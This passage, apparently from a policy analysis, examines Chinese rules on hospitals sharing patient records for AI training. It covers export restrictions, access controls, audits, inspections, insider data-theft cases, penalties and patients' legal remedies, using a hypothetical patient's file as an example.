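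Privacy is a better reason for controlling small exports. If a Shanghai developer misuses Gao's notes, he can complain to a Chinese regulator or sue in a Chinese court. Once the notes are abroad, he depends on a contract he did not negotiate and on a foreign organisation's willingness to honour it. He faces the same risk whether the hospital exports one record or 10,000, so it makes sense to require a legal route for even one.

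The main drawback of restricting transfers is that fewer outsiders can check models on Chinese patients. Thibaut describes approvals as discretionary and opaque, with no mechanism for coordinating the separate reviews. A leading hospital with its own lawyers can handle this, but a county hospital probably cannot, so foreign researchers are likely to get data mainly from large city hospitals. The American ban gives Chinese developers less access to American data, so they will also find it harder to learn whether their models work on patients elsewhere. Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Intl Cooperation Projects* cites experts in genetics and cancer research who expect the ban to affect important joint projects.

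International projects accounted for 84.5% of China's human genetic permits in 2024, according to a study that Thibaut cites. Supporters of the rules can point to this share as evidence that cooperation continues. But it is little help in estimating how many projects researchers abandoned, because most foreign collaborations need a permit and many domestic studies do not.

Hospitals in several countries could avoid much of this conflict by running the same open model on their own notes and exchanging only the results. Researchers could then compare the model's accuracy on Chinese, European and American patients without moving any records.

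## Security duties, inspections and penalties

Ward doctors, nurses, radiologists, pharmacists and billing clerks may all open Gao Feng's file during his nine days in hospital, before any developer sees it. The company that maintains the hospital's software can probably access it too. A developer's training data come from the same systems, so a hospital that cannot control who reads a file on the ward will struggle to control copies of it.

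### Who may open a file, and for how long

In June 2025 the National Health Commission and two other agencies issued a notice on how hospitals use electronic medical record information. The notice makes the hospital primarily responsible, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025). The hospital must give staff only the access their work requires, and only for a set time. It must train temporary staff, sign confidentiality agreements with outside service companies, and include proper use of records in performance evaluations. It must also make every action on a record traceable, using tools such as digital watermarks.

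Under such a system, a ward nurse could read Gao's notes from his arrival on 3 March until shortly after he left on 12 March. A pharmacist could see his drugs and allergies but not his family history. People's Daily's *守住保护患者隐私底线* (2026), a commentary on patient privacy, recommends that the screen also display the user's staff number and the time as a watermark. A leaked photograph of the screen would then show whose account had opened the file. The watermark helps much less if colleagues share passwords or someone copies records straight from the database.

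Hospitals often fall short of this. *Research on Corpus Construction for Hospital Data Security* (Yu, 2025), written from a hospital in Shaoxing, says that muddled access permissions and weak security awareness are common, but gives no figures. When regulators issued the notice, they promised regular monitoring and evaluation, according to MLex's *China tightens oversight of electronic medical records amid data-privacy push* (2025).

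Yu reports that the notice also repeats a ban from the older medical records rules, 国家卫生计生委's *医疗机构病历管理规定（2013年版）* (2013), on disclosure for purposes other than care, teaching and research. Training a model is hard to reconcile with the access rule, even when it counts as research, because the training program has to read thousands of complete files. A hospital could reasonably give the program's account access to a de-identified copy and close the account when the project ends.

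Medication histories have a narrower rule. In a July 2026 notice, the National Health Commission told health authorities and hospitals to grade access to these histories and use them only for a person's own care and for health administration, according to Legal Daily's *国家卫健委加强居民连续用药管理工作* (2026). Read literally, this rules out training a commercial model on them.

### Grading, audits and risk assessments

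The protection a record needs depends partly on its grade. The 2022 measures on hospital cybersecurity helped to establish graded protection, according to the People's Daily Overseas Edition commentary on medical data. The Data Security Law separately grades data as general, important or core, so a hospital has to apply both this scale and the five levels in the 2020 health data guide.

Two regular checks apply to these data:

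| | Compliance audit | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 May 2025 | 20 August 2026 |
| Main concern | Whether the hospital handles personal information lawfully | Whether data could leak or be altered or misused |
| Frequency | At least every two years for handlers with information on more than 10 million people; otherwise at reasonable intervals | Yearly for important data; at least every three years encouraged for other data |
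| Who does it | The hospital or an outside firm | The hospital or an outside firm |

Few hospitals hold information on more than 10 million people, but a platform that pools a large city's records could. Regulators can also order an outside audit after a leak of sensitive information on at least 100,000 people. According to Bird & Bird, a practice guide from the standards committee TC260 divides the audit into 26 areas, including the right to deletion. Organisations that process children's information must send the authorities an audit report by 31 January each year, a rule that affects nearly every general hospital.

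An auditor who asked for the legal basis for each dataset sent to a developer could find a missing consent that no patient would notice. But a hospital can normally audit itself and does not have to publish the result.

Handlers of important data must file a risk assessment report with the authority for their sector, which passes it to the cyberspace administration, which in turn shares it with the police and state security, according to Xinhua's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026). Regulators can demand an assessment by a certified firm. If a hospital refuses to fix a danger to national security or the public interest, regulators can order it to stop processing important data, as Legal Daily's *三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026) explains. In practice, such an order would more plausibly stop a data project than interrupt a ward's work. Regulators may not demand repeated outside assessments of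 the same incident or risk, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China, along with two other departments, jointly announce* (2026).

There is no official list of important health data, so it is unclear whether the yearly assessment duty applies to a given hospital. If the health authorities adopted the 100,000-person threshold used in Beijing's free-trade zone, most large hospitals would have to report every year. Until they decide, a hospital that has not been notified can treat the assessment as voluntary.

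### The draft guide for AI in health care

On 11 June 2026 TC260 published a draft security guide for AI in health care, with comments due by 24 June. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), doctors would remain the decision-makers and would have to review and confirm every diagnosis or treatment plan an AI system suggests, taking into account the patient's history and lifestyle. Hospitals would have to tell patients how far AI is involved in their care and let them refuse its use.

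These provisions govern the use of a finished tool. If Gao refused to let an AI system draft his discharge summary, his refusal would not stop the hospital from training the next version on the summary a doctor wrote instead. The PIPL's consent rules would apply to that training. In practice, the draft would require suppliers to let a doctor check and reject their product's output. TC260's practice guides are recommendations, so even a final version would carry no penalties of its own, although a court or inspector could use it as evidence of good practice.

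### Who inspects hospitals

Four kinds of authority can act when a hospital mishandles records:

| Authority | How a case usually starts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Health authorities | Hospital inspections and complaints | Issue written orders and fines, and in serious cases revoke licences |
| Cyberspace administration | Data inspections, complaints and reported leaks | Order corrections, confiscate unlawful income, and fine up to 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly turnover under the PIPL |
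| Police | Network security checks and criminal reports | Fine or detain people, and investigate crimes |
| Prosecutors | Police files, or harm to many people | Bring criminal charges and public-interest lawsuits |

In CCTV News' *网络数据安全新规今起施行* (2026), a Ministry of Public Security official said that, for the new risk assessments, the police will keep a register of data handlers in their area and check whether reports on important data are truthful.

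Health inspectors work from a yearly plan. Fujian province's copy of *2026年国家医疗随机监督抽查计划*, the national plan for random medical inspections, has 13 items for hospitals. One is the management of medical data, with malicious leaks and the buying and selling of patients' information as examples. Another is biomedical research, including ethics review, where inspectors would be most likely to come across an AI project.

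Inspectors visit 12% of hospitals, 10% of hospitals of traditional Chinese medicine and 3% of community health centres. If every province used these rates, inspectors would visit between about 3,900 and 4,600 hospitals each year. If hospitals were drawn at random each year, a hospital subject to the 12% rate would have about a 53% chance ($0.88^5$) of going five years without a visit. If a hospital has broken a policy but no law provides a penalty, inspectors issue a written opinion and report it to the health department, which sets a deadline for correction. They pass suspected crimes to other authorities.

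In their 2026 annual plan against misconduct in medicine, fourteen government departments made data security a separate task for the first time (甄, *14部门联合发布2026医药纠风工作要点*, 2026). The plan bans leaking, reselling and unauthorised use of medical data and calls for firm action against profiting from data (法治网, *14部门联合纠正医药购销领域和医疗服务不正之风*, 2026). In August 2026, four departments told hospitals to show clear results in protecting patients' information by the end of the year (CCTV News, *四部门发布《关于加强医院法治建设的意见》*, 2026).

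The ban on profiting from data is hard to reconcile with the state's push for hospitals to list datasets on exchanges. Officials presumably mean unlawful profit, but whether a profit is lawful depends on the same unsettled questions about consent and anonymisation. The plan also targets drug companies that disguise payments to doctors as research funding. A data licence with an undisclosed price could hide such payments, which is another reason for hospitals to publish their prices.

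### Theft by insiders

In the best-documented case of theft, an employee of Shanghai's Center for Disease Control and Prevention used another person's account to take the city's monthly list of newborn babies from early 2014 to July 2016. The employee sold the lists to a colleague at a district centre, who resold them. More than 300,000 records were sold. In February 2017 a Shanghai court sentenced eight people to between seven months and two years and three months in prison, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's top prosecuting body. The Procuratorate published the case as a model that May.

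A watermark might have pointed to the wrong person here, because the thief used someone else's login. A limit on how many records an account can export would have worked better.

Sentences for a theft of this size could now be longer. A judicial interpretation in force since June 2017 sets the threshold for a crime at 500 items of health information or 5,000 items of ordinary personal information, and halves both for people who obtained the information through their work. Cases involving ten times the threshold normally bring three to seven years in prison. Even if the newborns' entries counted as ordinary information, 300,000 entries would be far above that level.

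This kind of theft continues. Chen Wei writes in *严治隐形违规让行医坚守本心* (2026), a Legal Daily commentary, that a few medical staff still resell patients' data. The People's Daily commentary mentions the sale of pregnant women's details to businesses. Neither commentary gives the number of people involved.

Staff also expose patients without selling their data. In 2026 a trainee nurse at a hospital in Shanxi province posted photographs of an obstetric operation, including one showing the patient's intimate parts. The hospital had the trainee delete the post, ended the placement and apologised to the patient and family, according to People's Daily, which does not mention a fine.

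### Weak systems and outside recipients

In June 2025 Beijing's cyberspace office warned two companies and fined each 50,000 yuan for leaving systems open to the internet, according to Bird & Bird. One company had internal interfaces with no login check, and the other had an open search database. Users at foreign internet addresses took names, telephone numbers and other personal details. Bird & Bird does not identify either company as a hospital or say how many people the data covered. A hospital that built a searchable archive of ward notes for a developer could also leave it open to the internet.

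The fine was the lowest that the Data Security Law allowed for this offence, and about a ninth of what Minqing's county hospital earned from one database. The maximum was then 500,000 yuan for ordinary cases and two million for serious ones. Two weeks later, the cyberspace administration issued rules that let officials impose lighter penalties on organisations that repair the harm or cooperate, and require heavier penalties for anyone who offends again within a year.

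People who receive records for a legitimate task can also leak them. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 epidemic, a list of more than 6,000 people who had visited Jiaozhou Central Hospital in Shandong spread through chat groups. It included their names, addresses, telephone numbers and identity numbers. Local police found that two people who had received the list at work had forwarded it, one to a company group and one to relatives, and that a third person had passed it on. Police gave all three administrative detention, a penalty of up to 15 days for one offence.

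A software contractor or an AI developer could leak records in the same way, and on a larger scale. If the contractor works on the hospital's behalf, Gao would normally claim against the hospital, which could then try to recover the money under its contract. A confidentiality agreement helps the hospital recover the money but does not prevent the leak, so limits on copying matter more.

### What the penalties miss

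These cases all involved obvious breaches, such as lists for sale and open databases, and none involved training a model. Parents who receive sales calls a week after a birth may suspect a leak, and thousands of people can see a photograph posted in a chat group. But a patient would not notice a developer using their notes without consent unless a model later revealed some of them.

Inspectors also concentrate on what they can test from outside. In 2025 national and local authorities named nearly 4,000 apps and similar programs for breaches such as collecting too much information, according to Bird & Bird. Anyone can install an app and see what it asks for, but an inspector would have to read a hospital's contracts, consent forms and ethics committee decision to find out whether it had a legal ground for a training dataset.

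Criminal law could apply to such a project. Under the 2017 interpretation, sharing lawfully collected information without the consent of the person it describes counts as illegally providing it, unless the data are anonymised. A hospital that gave a developer identifiable histories of 1,000 patients without their consent or another legal basis would be above the threshold. Prosecutors might hesitate to charge a hospital that had removed names, passed ethics review and sold the data through a state-backed exchange, since other officials had encouraged the sale. But a hospital director cannot rely on this, and the risk may explain some of the reluctance to share records.

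Heavier fines alone would do little to stop reuse that nobody detects. As part of the yearly inspection plan, inspectors could ask each hospital for a list of the datasets it has given to outsiders, with the legal ground for each. The January 2025 rules on network data already require hospitals to keep a record of such transfers, so the list should exist.

### What patients can claim

Under the Civil Code, a hospital that leaks a patient's information or publishes their records without consent is liable to the patient. Under the PIPL, a handler whose processing causes harm must pay damages unless it proves that it was not at fault, so the patient does not have to prove fault.

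Gao would still have to link the leak to this hospital, even though a community centre, an insurer and perhaps a city platform also hold parts of his medical history. Courts can accept less than direct proof. In 2017 a Beijing court found it highly probable, without direct proof, that an airline and a ticket website had leaked a passenger's flight details. The passenger won an apology but no money.

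Compensation may be small. The PIPL bases it on the patient's loss or the handler's gain and leaves the amount to the court if neither is clear. At the price of the Shandong dataset, the hospital gained less than 30 yuan per patient. A patient who lost a job because of a leaked diagnosis could claim far more, and the Civil Code allows damages for serious mental distress. When many people each suffer a small harm, prosecutors or approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of the public.

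Patients can also complain to the authorities without going to court, but they first have to know that something happened. The PIPL requires a hospital to report a leak to regulators and tell the people affected, but the hospital need not tell those people if its measures have effectively prevented harm. Regulators can overrule that judgment.

Gao's most useful right against unauthorised training is probably the right to know how the hospital handles his information. He can ask whether it has given his record to a developer and on what legal ground, and he can sue if it refuses his request.
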